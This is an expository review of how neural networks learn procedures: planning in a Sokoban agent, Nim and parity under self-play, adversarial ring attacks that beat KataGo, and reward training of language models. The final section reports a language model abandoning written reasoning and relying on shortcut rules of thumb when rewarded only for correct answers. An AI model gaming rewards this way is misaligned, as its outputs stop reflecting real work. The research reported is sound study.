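Guez and colleagues also made trained networks wait for up to ten steps before the first move. This raised the success rate by about 5 per cent on a set of medium-difficulty levels that a smaller network had failed to solve in ten attempts. A network that gains from extra time on an unchanged board is probably working something out during that time. But they deliberately judged planning by behaviour alone, and a large collection of rules of thumb might produce the same behaviour.

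### Reading future moves from the activations

Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, used probes to look for plans inside a DRC. A probe is a simple classifier trained to predict something from a network's internal activity. For each square, one probe predicted whether the agent would later step onto it and from which direction, and another predicted whether the agent would push a box off it and in which direction. Each probe had five possible outputs, the four directions and "never".

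The probe might compute the answer itself, so Bush and colleagues gave it only the 32 numbers that one layer held for the square in question, and they trained a second probe on the board for comparison. The probes that used the network's activity did far better. Adding the eight surrounding squares helped them very little but helped the comparison probe a lot, which suggests that the network had already gathered the relevant information at each square.

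Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, trained similar probes on their own DRC and tested them on hard levels. The probes had F1 scores of 86.4 per cent for box moves and 72.3 per cent for the agent's own moves. F1 combines the share of a probe's predictions that are right with the share of actual cases it finds. The box probe predicted at least 90 per cent of box moves 50 steps in advance.

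Probe readings after each run through the layers show plans taking shape. In Bush and colleagues' examples, paths grow forwards from boxes and backwards from targets, often several at once. In one level, the first plan sent a box down a corridor to a nearby target, where it would have cut the agent off from another box. A few updates later, the network had replaced this with a longer route that left the corridor open. When Bush and colleagues held the agent still for five steps, the probes' predictions of its later moves kept improving.

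The agent also found a way to get extra time to plan. Taufeeque and colleagues saw that it often walked in a circle near the start of a level without touching a box, although each step reduced its reward by 0.1 in their version of the game. Its plan grew by 2.03 squares per step during these circles, compared with 1.37 at similar moments elsewhere. Forcing it to wait six steps at the start removed about 75 per cent of the early circles.

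### Changing the plan

A successful probe is weak evidence that a network plans, because a network can contain information it never uses. The same doubt applies to the sorted lists that Mylonas and Spyropoulos decoded from their network's early steps. Researchers can test whether an agent uses the information by changing the activity that the probe reads and observing what the agent does.

Bush and colleagues built levels with a short route and a long one, where the agent normally took the short one. To make a square's numbers represent "never", they added the probe's weights for that answer:

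g′ = g + w

Here g is the list of 32 numbers for the square, and w is the list of weights. They did this along the short route and added the weights for the appropriate direction at the start of the long one. The intervention counted as a success only if the agent then solved the level by the long route. For comparison, they repeated the test with random weights of similar size. The table gives the success rates on 200 levels of each type.

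| What the intervention changed | Layer | Probe's weights | Random weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's route | 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% |
| Agent's route | 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% |
| Agent's route | 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% |
| Box's route | 1 | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| Box's route | 2 | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| Box's route | 3 | 80.6% | 4.1% |

Random weights often worked too, perhaps because any disturbance along the short route can divert the agent from it. The evidence for the box plan therefore comes mostly from the third layer, where random weights almost never worked. The decoded plan also changed after successful interventions, so the agent seems to have followed a new plan instead of just being diverted from the old one.

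These were simple levels made for the test. Taufeeque and colleagues intervened on ordinary hard levels, with a method that adjusts the size of each change. Their results show how far prediction and influence can differ:

| Probe | F1 score | Interventions that changed the behaviour as intended |
|---|---|---|
| Direction of box moves | 86.4% | 49.3% |
| Direction of agent moves | 72.3% | 7.1% |
| Next box to move | 74.2% | 5.5% |
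| Next target to fill | 54.3% | 4.6% |

The probe for the next box predicted well, but changing what it read hardly affected the agent. Someone who saw only the probe score might have concluded that the network first picks a box and then plans its route. The box-direction figure is probably too low, because the agent resisted pushes that would obviously have ruined the level. When the researchers tried all three alternative directions and counted a success if any worked, the rate rose to 82.5 per cent.

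An intervention can also fail when the network does use the information. Changing one square leaves the rest of the old plan in place, and the probe may have identified the wrong numbers to change. A year later, members of the same group edited the agent's planned moves more directly and raised the success rate on this easier measure from 20.7 to 53.2 per cent. They add that these plans matter only while the agent is not pushing a box. That would also explain why the agent's route was so easy to change in Bush and colleagues' levels, where it first had to walk to the boxes.

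### How a path grows

In that later work, *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) examined the network's weights instead of using probes. The DRC has 96 channels, each holding one number per square. They found that 59 represent future paths. A typical one is active wherever the agent will later push a box to the right. Future moves and the current board together predicted the activity of the box channels with an average correlation of 0.66, compared with less than 0.2 for the board alone.

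Erasing what the 59 path channels carried over from earlier steps reduced the success rate on medium levels by 57.6 per cent. Doing the same to the other 37 channels reduced it by 10.5 per cent. Erasing 37 randomly chosen path channels still reduced it by 41.3 per cent, so the number of channels does not fully explain the difference.

The weights between these channels extend a path one square at a time. Suppose a box stands on square 1 of a clear corridor and its target is square 7. In simplified form, the "push right" channel first becomes active at square 1, where the box is, and at square 6, next to the target. One update extends the path to squares 2 and 5, and another to squares 3 and 4, which completes a plan of six pushes. Other weights let a path turn a corner, but they are weaker, so the network tends to continue straight until something blocks the way.

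A wall makes the activity on its square negative. The weights that extend a path also spread this negative activity back along it, erasing the last few steps so that another route can form. To test this, the researchers forced the negative values at a wall to be positive, and the network then planned a route straight through the wall. Across 512 levels, this change stopped the erasure in 85.1 per cent of cases in the channels for moves more than about ten steps ahead, but in only 48.9 per cent in the channels for nearer moves, partly because negative values there have other uses.

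When two routes lead from the same box, the channels for different directions suppress each other until only one route remains active. Setting the weights responsible for this suppression to zero left both routes active. This is much stronger evidence for a procedure than a probe score, because it identifies the parts that carry out the procedure and predicts what happens when one is removed.

The network takes the first path that connects to the target, without comparing the paths' lengths. The researchers started it with two partly completed paths, one of 13 squares and one of 7, each two squares short of the target. It chose the longer path. When they left the longer path three squares short and the shorter one two squares short, it chose the shorter path. In ordinary play, both paths start from nothing and grow at about the same speed, so the shorter one connects first and the rule works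 well.

### Corridors longer than those in training

Since the same weights apply to every square, the planning layers can run on a grid of any size. Only the final part of the DRC, which turns the plan into a move, needs a grid of the training size. In 2024, Taufeeque and colleagues replaced that part with a small set of probes that matched the original's move 77.9 per cent of the time. The modified network solved 64 of 484 collected levels larger than 10 × 10 in both directions, including some with three to four times the area of the training levels. It solved 221 of 486 levels no larger than those in training. Many of the collected levels are also hard for people, so size is not the only reason for the low scores.

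To isolate the effect of distance, the researchers built simpler levels in which the agent has to push boxes along a single zigzag corridor, with no difficult choices. The network solved these on grids of up to 15 × 15 and failed on all larger ones, no matter how long it waited before moving.

According to the 2025 analysis, this happens because the activity that represents a path weakens as the path grows. On one 40 × 40 level, it could not extend the plan beyond 10 to 15 squares. Training never required stronger activity because boxes and targets were always fairly close together. Multiplying the weights that maintain and extend the plan by 1.2 let the network solve zigzag levels up to 25 × 25 and the 40 × 40 level. (The paper's main text gives 1.4 for the largest level, but its appendix reports that the plan got stuck in a loop at that setting.) The network failed on still larger levels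 for the same reason.

This failure resembles the Neural GPU's failure on long carries. Exact states like those in Rodionov and Prokhorenkova's network would stop a path from fading, but that network had to be trained on hints, which are the algorithm's intermediate steps.

### A search fitted to small levels

Researchers disagree about whether to call this procedure a search. Bush and colleagues think it strongly resembles bidirectional search, which works from the start and the goal at once. In 2024, Taufeeque and colleagues could find no values attached to competing plans, so they concluded, with low confidence, that the network did not generate several plans and choose the best. They later found competing paths and a way of choosing between them, which makes "search" a reasonable description.

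The DRC's planning procedure is not a general search algorithm like A*, which explores sequences of moves in order of their estimated cost and will solve any solvable level given enough time and memory. The DRC soon stops benefiting from extra waiting steps, and its success rate falls slightly after more than 16 of them. In one small level, it never stopped trying to put two boxes on the same target. Moving the agent by one square can also change which plan it picks, for no reason the researchers could find.

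An explicit search can find solutions that the network misses. Guez and colleagues report that a nine-layer DRC solved 80 per cent of the hard levels in less than 48 minutes, while a tree search guided by a small DRC solved 94 per cent but took ten hours. They describe what the network learned as "an algorithm for approximate planning that is tailored to the domain", which fits the later findings well.

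The network's design supplied part of this algorithm. A Sokoban move changes only neighbouring squares, and the DRC's updates pass information between neighbouring squares, so a path can grow on the network's internal grid the way a box moves on the real one. Guez and colleagues trained a network of about the same size whose memory was a plain list of numbers instead of a grid. It solved 74 per cent of new levels, while the DRC solved 99 per cent. A large network with a grid but no memory between moves reached 96 per cent.

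Building in more of a planning method did not help. Value Iteration Networks, which imitate a standard planning calculation on a grid, solved only 56 per cent of levels. The DRC's designers gave it a memory suited to planning and enough updates to plan, and training on reward determined what those updates computed.

More computation also helped the network generalise. After training on only 10,000 levels, the full DRC had a success rate 6.5 percentage points lower on new levels than on training levels. The gap was 33.5 points for a version with one layer and one update per move. The extra layers and updates let the DRC apply local rules more often, whereas extra memory had only helped Zaremba and colleagues' controllers count steps.

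Taufeeque and colleagues found the same kinds of path channels and extension weights in four more DRCs trained from different random starts, so the procedure was not unique to one training run. They caution that a transformer or a network without a grid-shaped memory might learn a different algorithm for the same game.

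## Nim and Go, where self-play missed a general rule

Nobody knows a quick rule for solving every Sokoban level, so a network can only approximate good play. Nim has a quick rule for perfect play, simple enough to work out on paper, but the programs that Zhou and Riis (2022) trained in *Impartial Games* with the method behind AlphaZero did not find it. Go has no known rule for perfect play. The same method has produced Go programs far stronger than any human, but they misjudge one kind of position that amateurs handle easily.

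### The rule for Nim

Two players take turns removing counters from a set of heaps. On each turn, a player takes one or more counters from a single heap, and whoever takes the last counter wins. To find a winning move, write the heap sizes in binary, one below the other. Then write 1 under each column that has an odd number of 1s and 0 under each of the others. This operation is the exclusive-or, and its result is the nim-sum. For heaps of 3, 4 and 5, it looks like this:

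| Heap | Binary |
|---|---|
| 3 | 011 |
| 4 | 100 |
| 5 | 101 |
| Nim-sum | 010 |

The nim-sum here is 2. The winning strategy is always to move to a position whose nim-sum is zero, which means replacing a heap with the exclusive-or of its size and the nim-sum. For the heap of 3, the exclusive-or of 011 and 010 is 001, or 1. The same calculation gives 6 for the heap of 4 and 7 for the heap of 5, but players may not add counters, so reducing 3 to 1 is the only winning move.

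The strategy works because a player who leaves a nim-sum of zero can always do so again. Any move from a zero position changes exactly one heap, so at least one column changes from even to odd and the nim-sum is no longer zero. Some heap then has a 1 in the leftmost column where the nim-sum has a 1. Replacing that heap's size with the exclusive-or of its size and the nim-sum makes the nim-sum zero again. This turns the heap's 1 in that column into a 0 and changes nothing to its left, so the heap gets smaller and the move is legal. The empty board also has nim-sum zero, so the player who keeps returning to zero eventually takes the last counter.

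Nim matters to the study of other games because of the Sprague–Grundy theorem. According to the theorem, if both players in a finite game always have the same moves available and the last to move wins, every position in that game is equivalent to a single Nim heap.

### Five, six and seven heaps

Zhou and Riis used boards with starting heaps of 1, 3, 5, 7 and 9 counters, and added heaps of 11 and 13 for the larger versions. The program played against itself, using the tree search and training method that AlphaNPI had borrowed from AlphaZero. The search used a policy network to propose moves and a value network to estimate who would win.

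| Heaps | Positions | Simulations per move | Value network's accuracy | Policy network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3,840 | 50 | 90% | Much better than random |
| 6 | 46,080 | 60 | Above 60% | Smaller advantage |
| 7 | 645,120 | 100 | Around 50% | Almost the same as random |

Most Nim positions are wins for the player about to move, which makes the value network's figures harder to interpret. On the five-heap board, once the other heaps are fixed, at most one size of the heap that started with 7 makes the nim-sum zero, so 384 of the 3,840 positions are losses. A network that always answered "win" would also score 90 per cent over all the positions. The five-heap network's 90 per cent therefore doesn't show that it could tell wins from losses. On a random sample from the seven-heap board, always answering "win" would score about 94 per cent. The seven-heap network did much worse than that,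 probably because its estimates stayed close to zero.

The policy results and the individual positions that Zhou and Riis examined are better evidence. At the start of five-heap Nim, the policy network gave a probability of 97.9 per cent to the winning move, taking the whole heap of 9. If a player instead takes two counters from the heap of 7, the position becomes 1, 3, 5, 5, 9, and the only winning reply is to take seven from the heap of 9. The network gave 97.4 per cent to taking eight. The search then ran 4.2 million simulations and tried the winning move in only about nine of them, even though the value network correctly rated taking eight as a losing move. A trained program almost never opens by taking two from the heap of 7, so this position was probably rare in later training.

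The search did correct the program's move in one six-heap position, after 65,536 simulations. On the opening position with seven heaps, it failed even with 4.2 million, because the policy network rated all moves about equally and the value network rated all the resulting positions close to even. (The paper lists taking seven from the heap of 9 as a winning move there, but the correct number is three.) AlphaNPI's sorter needed only five simulations per step to correct many of its network's mistakes, but it could test each short subprogram as soon as that subprogram stopped, whereas in Nim the only test comes at the end of the game.

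Zhou and Riis distinguish a "champion", which wins from the starting position, from an "expert", which finds the best move in every position. Their example is a board with one heap of 2 and a hundred heaps of 1. The first player wins by taking both counters from the heap of 2. After that, every move removes one whole heap, so the players' choices don't affect who wins. A program can become a champion by memorising that first move. To be an expert, it has to determine in each position whether the number of remaining heaps is odd or even.

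The program's Elo rating, a score based on wins and losses, was closer to a measure of championship. It rose quickly with five heaps and levelled off with seven after about 420 rounds of training. But the opponents were all earlier versions of the program, so a rising rating showed only that it was getting better at beating them.

### Why results reveal so little about parity

The parity of a string of bits is whether it has an odd or even number of 1s, and the nim-sum consists of one parity per column. Changing any single bit changes the parity, so someone who knows every bit but one can only guess. Zhou and Riis contrast this with chess and Go, where part of the board usually gives some idea of who is ahead.

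This also means that a nearly correct rule scores no better than guessing. Suppose a network computes the parity of 49 random bits but ignores one of them. It gives the right answer whenever that bit is 0 and the wrong answer whenever it is 1, so it scores 50 per cent. Gradient training depends on small improvements showing up in the score. *Exploring Parity Challenges in Reinforcement Learning through Curriculum Learning with Noisy Labels* (Zhou and Riis, 2023) summarises a 2017 proof by Shalev-Shwartz, Shamir and Shammah that, on uniformly random n-bit strings, the variance of the gradient across target functions is at most C/2ⁿ for some constant C. For long strings, the gradient therefore contains almost no information about which function to learn. In the 2017 experiments, on 30-bit strings, a standard network did no better than guessing.

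Self-play also adds wrong labels. After each game, the program labels every position the winner faced as a win and every position the loser faced as a loss. The position 1, 4, 5 has nim-sum zero, so the player to move should lose. But if the opponent later makes a mistake and that player wins, the program labels the position a win. Both sides make mistakes constantly early in training.

To measure how much this matters, Zhou and Riis trained a small recurrent network on parity directly, with some of the labels wrong. The share of wrong labels started at ρ₀ and fell as the network's accuracy x rose above one half:

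ρ = 2ρ₀(1 − x)

If 5 per cent of the labels were wrong at first, 2.5 per cent were still wrong when the network reached 75 per cent accuracy. With strings of 20 bits, the network learned parity even when 45 per cent of the labels started out wrong. With 100 bits, it failed if more than 5 per cent did. Many of the training strings had few non-zero bits, which makes parity easier to learn, so Zhou and Riis expect real self-play to be harder still. But their experiment involved no game, and it guaranteed that the labels would improve as the network did. In self-play, that improvement depends on the program playing better.

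### How much was parity to blame?

Zhou and Riis ran two controlled experiments on the five-heap board to test whether parity was the obstacle. In one, they replaced the networks with tables that store a separate entry for each position. The table chose the right move in about 80 per cent of positions, roughly twice the policy network's rate. So the training method could teach good moves on a small board, but the networks were worse at learning them. However, a table can't generalise to positions it hasn't visited, so it would be useless on a board with too many positions to visit them all.

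In the other experiment, each player could take counters only from certain heaps. The best play is then to take one counter at a time to make the supply last. The program learned this within ten rounds of training. Zhou and Riis take the contrast as support for the parity explanation, but the change that removed parity also made taking one counter the right move in every position, so the policy network no longer had to count anything.

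This also weakens their argument that, because the input format worked for the easier game, it was not a problem. The program received each counter as a separate 1 or 0. The last column of the nim-sum is the parity of the total number of counters, so on the seven-heap board the network had to find the parity of 49 inputs. If the heap sizes had been written in binary, each column would have had only seven bits. Their recurrent network learned parity perfectly at 20 bits, so a different interface might have made seven heaps manageable. They acknowledge that they did not prove that the method cannot master Nim, and they suggest trying networks that ignore the order of the heaps.

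### Partial credit in sorting

Sorting and Nim differ in their rewards. In sorting, every swap of two out-of-order neighbours removes one inversion, wherever in the list it happens. A designer can therefore measure and reward the progress of a sorter that has learned only to make such swaps.

In Nim, a move close to a winning one can be as bad as any other losing move. With heaps of 3, 4 and 5, reducing the first heap to 1 wins, but reducing it to 2 or 0 loses. A designer could reward every move that leaves a nim-sum of zero, but that reward would contain the complete solution. It is hard to think of a weaker hint that would still help, though there are many for sorting.

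A program can learn some of Nim easily near the end of the game, when a search can look ahead to the last counter. With two heaps left, for instance, the winning strategy is to make them equal and keep them equal. But a program that has learned to compare two heaps is still far from learning the rule for seven heaps.

### Networks that do learn parity

Parity is much easier to learn when the training data shows intermediate steps. For the bits 1, 0, 1, 1, the running parities are 1, 1, 0, 1. Each depends only on the previous parity and the current bit, so the network only has to learn a two-input rule, and a mistake is visible at the step where it happens. *How Reinforcement Learning After Next-Token Prediction Facilitates Learning* (2025) notes that learning parity on random bits probably takes exponentially many examples without these steps but is efficient with them. *A Sharper Picture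 of Generalization in Transformers* (2026) proves a favourable learning bound for the parity of all the input bits with the steps, and a much weaker one without them.

The choice of inputs also matters. Zhou and Riis describe a recurrent network that failed to learn parity from 100,000 random 50-bit strings but succeeded with the same number of strings when their lengths varied from 1 to 50. Single bits are easy to connect with the answer when a string is short or mostly zeros. *Provable Advantage of Curriculum Learning on Parity Targets with Mixed Inputs* (2023) gives positive results for training that starts with strings that are mostly zeros.

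Recent theory extends some of this to learning from reward. *Transformers with RL or SFT Provably Learn Sparse Boolean Functions, But Differently* (2025) proves that a simplified transformer can learn every step of a parity calculation in a single update if it is rewarded for each correct step. But that reward compares each step with the right answer, so it is closer to imitation than to a reward for winning. The 2025 work on next-token prediction applies reward only after the model has trained on a mixture of sequences, some of which contain the steps. *Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason* (2026) argues that rewarding outcomes alone can be enough, but only with the right data. Self-play in Nim provided neither worked steps nor a reliable supply of easy, correctly labelled positions.

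A program can also avoid most of the calculation if it remembers the previous position. *Overcoming a Learning Bottleneck in Impartial Games* (2024) shows that an agent with limited computation per move faces a barrier when it is given only the current board, and that adding recent history is one way around it. If the last position had nim-sum zero and the opponent has changed one heap, the new nim-sum is the exclusive-or of that heap's old and new sizes, so the agent doesn't have to combine all the heaps. For example, if the opponent reduces 5 to 2 in the position 1, 4, 5, the new nim-sum is the exclusive-or of 5 and 2, which is 7, and the winning reply is to reduce 4 to 3. This method works only for an agent that is already winning, because it relies on the previous nim-sum being zero. Zhou and Riis left history out because the current position already determines the best move. That is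 true, but without history the network has to do the harder calculation.

### Circular groups in Go

In Go, players take turns placing stones on a grid, and each tries to surround more territory than the other. The empty points next to a connected group of stones are its liberties. When the opponent fills the last one, the whole group comes off the board.

KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program, learned by playing itself. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained a second program, the adversary, solely to beat KataGo. The adversary could query KataGo's network but not inspect its weights. It trained against fixed copies of KataGo, starting with weak early versions. The first adversary won 99.9 per cent of its games against KataGo playing without search, by tricking it into passing too early. After Wang and colleagues added a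 rule to prevent this, a new adversary learned to lure KataGo into forming a large ring of stones, then surround and capture the ring.

The table gives the ring attack's results. A "visit" is one step of the search KataGo runs before each move. With 4,096 visits, KataGo is already much stronger than the best human players.

| KataGo's search | Games | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| None, with the passing rule | 1,048 | 100% |
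| 4,096 visits, with the passing rule | 1,052 | 95.7% |
| 4,096 visits | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1 million visits | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million visits | 50 | 72% |

The adversary is not a strong player, and human amateurs beat it. KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at more than 99 per cent for most of the game, often until one move before it lost the ring. More search helped but was not a practical fix, since 10 million visits can take over an hour per move.

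One of the researchers, a Go expert, learned the attack from the adversary's games and used it to win more than 90 per cent of his games against a top-ranked KataGo program online. He also won after giving the program nine extra stones at the start, an enormous advantage. Other strong Go programs had the same weakness, although the adversary, trained only against KataGo, won 6.1 per cent of games against Leela Zero and 3.5 per cent against ELF OpenGo.

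### Why self-play had not revealed it

KataGo had played millions of games against itself without correcting this error. This is partly because rings are uncommon, but also because both sides in self-play use the same network. If the network rates a ring as safe, the defender has no reason to protect it, and the attacker has no reason to make the many moves needed to surround and capture it. The ring then survives, so the result of the game matches the mistaken evaluation.

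Random test games between strong programs would not reveal the error either, just as random sums did not reveal the Neural GPU's failures on long carries. The adversary found it because it was rewarded only for beating KataGo, so it could play moves that would lose against anyone who noticed the threat. Wang and colleagues point out that idealised forms of self-play converge to a strategy that no opponent can exploit. KataGo's training evidently had not reached one, even though its average play was superhuman.

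### New attacks after each defence

In December 2022, KataGo's developers began starting 0.08 per cent of its self-play games from positions where a ring attack was under way. The original adversary soon stopped winning, but after further training it won 47 per cent of games at 4,096 visits. Tseng, McLean and colleagues then tested later versions of this defence and two others in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024). In one, KataGo and an adversary took turns training against each other for nine rounds. The other was a new Go program built around a vision transformer instead of a convolutional network like KataGo's.

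| Defended program | New attack | Visits | Attack's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | Ring | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Gift of two stones | 512 | 91% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Larger ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of training | Ring, from the ninth round's adversary | 65,536 | 42% |
| Nine rounds of training | Ring, from a separately trained adversary | 512 | 81% |
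| Nine rounds of training | The same | 4,096 | 4% |
| Vision transformer | Ring | 65,536 | 78% |

The defences made attacks harder. The defended program usually beat the attacks it had trained against, and the separately trained adversary had little success once the program searched more. But the program kept losing to new versions of the ring that differed in size, location or the stones inside. These differences hardly matter to a person defending against the ring. The defended networks seem to have learned particular kinds of ring, much as the retrained Neural GPUs learned carries of 20 digits and still failed at 30.

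The gift attack exploits a weakness other than rings. It leads KataGo to give away two stones needlessly, and a rule against repeating positions then prevents KataGo from recapturing. The network's input marks the moves that this rule forbids on the current board, but KataGo still fails to anticipate the problem.

Networks that combine the two designs have not clearly solved the problem either. *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (2024) tests one such hybrid against the ring attack. Tseng and colleagues describe another group's hybrid as more robust than a similar convolutional network but still vulnerable. They remain somewhat hopeful about defence because protecting a program against any fixed attack takes little compute, although finding enough different attacks to train on takes a lot.

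### Does KataGo lack a rule for counting liberties?

One explanation, which Tseng and colleagues attribute to KataGo's developer, is that a convolutional network learns a local method for deciding whether a group is safe, and that this method fails on larger groups. Such a network passes information between neighbouring points, which could cause errors when a group forms a ring. Suppose each stone adds its own liberties to the number found so far and passes on the total. On an open chain, the count stops at the end and is correct, but on a ring it goes round again. A ring of 20 stones with five liberties would seem to have ten after two circuits and fifteen after three, so a group in serious danger would look safe.

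This is an illustration, and nobody has shown that KataGo counts this way, though some evidence fits. Wang and colleagues compared a position containing a ring with one in which changing a single stone broke the ring. A few channels in layer 26 responded very differently to the two positions, while earlier layers showed no comparable pattern. Training against the attack changed the same channels. These findings suggest where the error arises, but not what the network computes there.

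The vision transformer is evidence against the simplest version of the explanation, because it can pass information directly between any two points on the board and still lost to rings. It misjudged them even on 11 × 11 boards, where they can't be very long. Tseng and colleagues conclude that convolution is not the cause and suspect self-play instead. But the two explanations are compatible, because a transformer can also learn a local method, and self-play would put little pressure on it to learn a better one.

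The attacks therefore show that KataGo has no method for judging the safety of groups that works for every shape, but not that it lacks a general method for counting liberties. A correct count would not be enough to play well, since a group's safety also depends on future moves. KataGo also judges most groups well, including in positions it has never seen, so it has learned more than a list of shapes. It may have a broadly useful counting method that fails on rings, or it may count correctly and mispredict the fight that follows. To find out, researchers could use the approach Taufeeque and colleagues used on the Sokoban player. They would identify the weights that carry the information around a ring, change them, and see whether KataGo starts defending its stones.

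## Language models rewarded for correct answers

KataGo started with random weights and learned Go entirely from its own games. A language model has already trained on code for all the standard sorting algorithms before reward training begins. Reward training could add a procedure that the model lacked or make the model more reliable at one it could already carry out.

### Groups of attempts

In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), the model usually writes some reasoning and then an answer. The reward r is 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if not, and it normally doesn't depend on the reasoning.

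A common training method, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), makes several attempts at each problem and compares them. Attempt i receives the score

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of r) / (standard deviation of r)

Training makes every word of an attempt more likely if the attempt's score is positive and less likely if it is negative. Training also limits the size of each update. If two of eight attempts are correct, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each correct attempt scores +1.73 and each wrong one scores −0.58. If all eight are wrong, every score is zero and the model learns nothing from that problem.

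The score also applies to the whole attempt. If a response contains a mistaken step but ends with the correct answer, training reinforces the mistake along with the rest of the response.

Researchers often give a model many attempts at each problem to find out what it can do at all. Pass@k is the share of problems for which at least one of k attempts is correct. If a model solves a problem with probability p on each attempt, the chance that at least one of k attempts is correct is 1 − (1 − p)^k. With p = 0.01, this chance is 1 per cent for one attempt and 92 per cent for 256.

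The ranking of two models can therefore depend on k. For example, a model that always solves half of the problems and never solves the rest scores 50 per cent at every k. A model that solves each problem in 5 per cent of its attempts scores 5 per cent on pass@1 and almost 100 per cent on pass@256.

### Correct schedules from badly sorted lists

Alam and Rastogi, in *Limits of Generalization in RLVR*, applied this training to Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model from the Chinese company Alibaba. In one of their tasks, activity scheduling, the model has to choose as many activities as possible from a table without any overlap. The standard method sorts the activities by end time and then goes down the list, taking each one that starts no earlier than the last chosen one ended:

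| Activity | Start | End | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 04:48 | 06:14 | Take |
| 1 | 06:09 | 07:24 | Skip, because it overlaps with 5 |
| 2 | 07:13 | 08:23 | Take |
| 3 | 07:29 | 09:28 | Skip, because it overlaps with 2 |
| 4 | 08:24 | 10:18 | Take |

The correct output is the sequence 5, 2, 4 and the number 3. Every problem had between 5 and 16 activities and exactly one best schedule. The test problems differed in length from the training problems.

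One reward checked only the number of activities, another checked the exact sequence, and a third gave partial credit for a sequence that started correctly. After training, Alam and Rastogi drew 256 responses to each of 462 test problems. The table shows how often the most common answer was right, and how often the sorted list that the model wrote first was exactly right.

| Reward | Number of activities | Sequence | Sorted list |
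|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 24% | 0.4% | 0.17% |
| Number of activities | 68% | 34% | 0.43% |
| Exact sequence | 74% | 72% | 2.01% |
| Partial credit for the sequence | 75% | 71% | 1.85% |

(The paper also says that, under the sequence rewards, at least one of the 256 sequences was right for about 60 per cent of problems. That share can't be lower than the share for the most common sequence, so at least one of these figures must be wrong.)

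Rewarding only the number of activities also produced much better sequences. This is encouraging because a whole sequence is harder to guess than a small number. In 256 attempts at each problem before training, the model gave the right number at least once on nearly every problem, but the right sequence on only 14 per cent.

It is harder to explain why the model's sorted lists were almost never right when its schedules usually were, since sorting is the first step of the standard method. Alam and Rastogi conclude that the written sort does not reliably determine the schedule. That is plausible, but a badly sorted list can still lead to the right schedule. If the model put activity 4 before activity 3 in the table above, the method would still choose 5, 2 and 4, and GRPO would reinforce the bad sort.

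The figure of 2 per cent may also be too low. A program searched each response for paragraphs that mention sorting, cut them off at words such as "so" or "next", and read the activity numbers from what remained. If it found no complete list, the response counted as wrong, so the program could have missed a correct list in a separate paragraph. A more lenient measure, the longest stretch of a list in the response that matched the correct order, averaged about half the list after training on sequence rewards. The sorting was therefore probably still poor.

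Rewarding only the sorting step ruined the schedules because the model began to submit the sorted list as its schedule. The model could still recover if the reward changed after 10 updates. After 30 it could not, perhaps because every attempt at a problem failed in the same way, so GRPO had no differences between attempts to learn from. A reward that combined the sort, the number and the sequence restored the schedules but did not improve the sorting.

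### Answers without reasoning

The other task was to find the longest increasing subsequence, the longest selection of numbers from a list that increases from left to right. In the list 797, 476, 335, 452, 606, it is 335, 452, 606, which has length 3.

When Alam and Rastogi rewarded only the correct length, the model soon stopped writing out its reasoning and gave just the answer. Its most common answer for the length was right more often than before training, but it rarely found the subsequence itself. A small bonus for visible reasoning kept the responses long but did not make the reasoning useful. Nearly all the responses contained Python code, compared with 35 per cent before training, but the model did not work through the code to reach its answer.

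Alam and Rastogi then tried to predict the model's answers from simple features of each list, such as the share of neighbouring pairs that increase. They measured the fit by R², which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for predictions no better than always guessing the average. R² was about zero before training, 0.74 after training on the length, and 0.87 with the bonus for reasoning. They take this as evidence that reward strengthened rules of thumb.

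But the answers of a model that solved the problem correctly might also be easy to predict. The features included the results of several approximate methods for finding the longest increasing subsequence, and these methods often give the right length on short lists. The paper doesn't report how well the same features predict the true lengths. The loss of written reasoning is better evidence of a shortcut, because a model that answers immediately has little opportunity to compare many subsequences.

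Rewarding the exact subsequence worked better and, as in scheduling, left less room for guessing because it checked more of the answer. The share of problems for which the most common sequence was right rose from about 8 to 42 per cent, while the share for which the most common length was right rose only from 58 to 63 per cent.

Both tasks used one small model and only 120 updates, although a check with Meta's Llama-3.1-8B showed similar trends. Half of the problems included a hint that named the standard method, but the hints made no significant difference. The model may have already known the methods but had trouble carrying them out.

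### The case that reward adds no new abilities

In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) argue that current reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) mostly makes models more reliable at what they can already do. They compared models before and after reward training on mathematics, programming and problems that include pictures. The trained models solved more problems when given one attempt at each, but the original models caught up and overtook them when both had tens or hundreds of attempts.

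On one mathematics benchmark, an original model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9 per cent more problems than its reward-trained version when both had 128 attempts at each problem. In another experiment, training raised the share of training problems solved in one attempt (pass@1) from 26.1 to 42.5 per cent, but the share solved at least once in 256 attempts (pass@256) fell steadily. The original models could also solve nearly all the problems that the trained models could solve.

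Some of the original models' successes could have been lucky guesses, so Yue and colleagues read the reasoning for the hardest problems. In one set of school mathematics problems, the original model solved 25 at least once but in fewer than 5 per cent of attempts. For 24 of them, at least one response contained valid reasoning. The programming results followed the same pattern, and a program is very unlikely to pass a full set of tests by luck.

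They also measured how likely the original model was to write the trained model's responses. Perplexity, the measure they used, is

PPL = exp(−(1/T) Σ log P(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁))

where T is the number of tokens (words or parts of words) in the response and P is the probability that the model gives to each token. The trained model's responses had low perplexity under the original model, so Yue and colleagues conclude that the original could already produce them.

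This part of the evidence is weaker because it comes from only two problems, with 16 responses from each model, and because a rare but decisive step may barely affect an average. If the original model gives one token in a 1,000-token response a probability of one in a million, that token makes the whole response very unlikely but raises the perplexity by only about 1.4 per cent.

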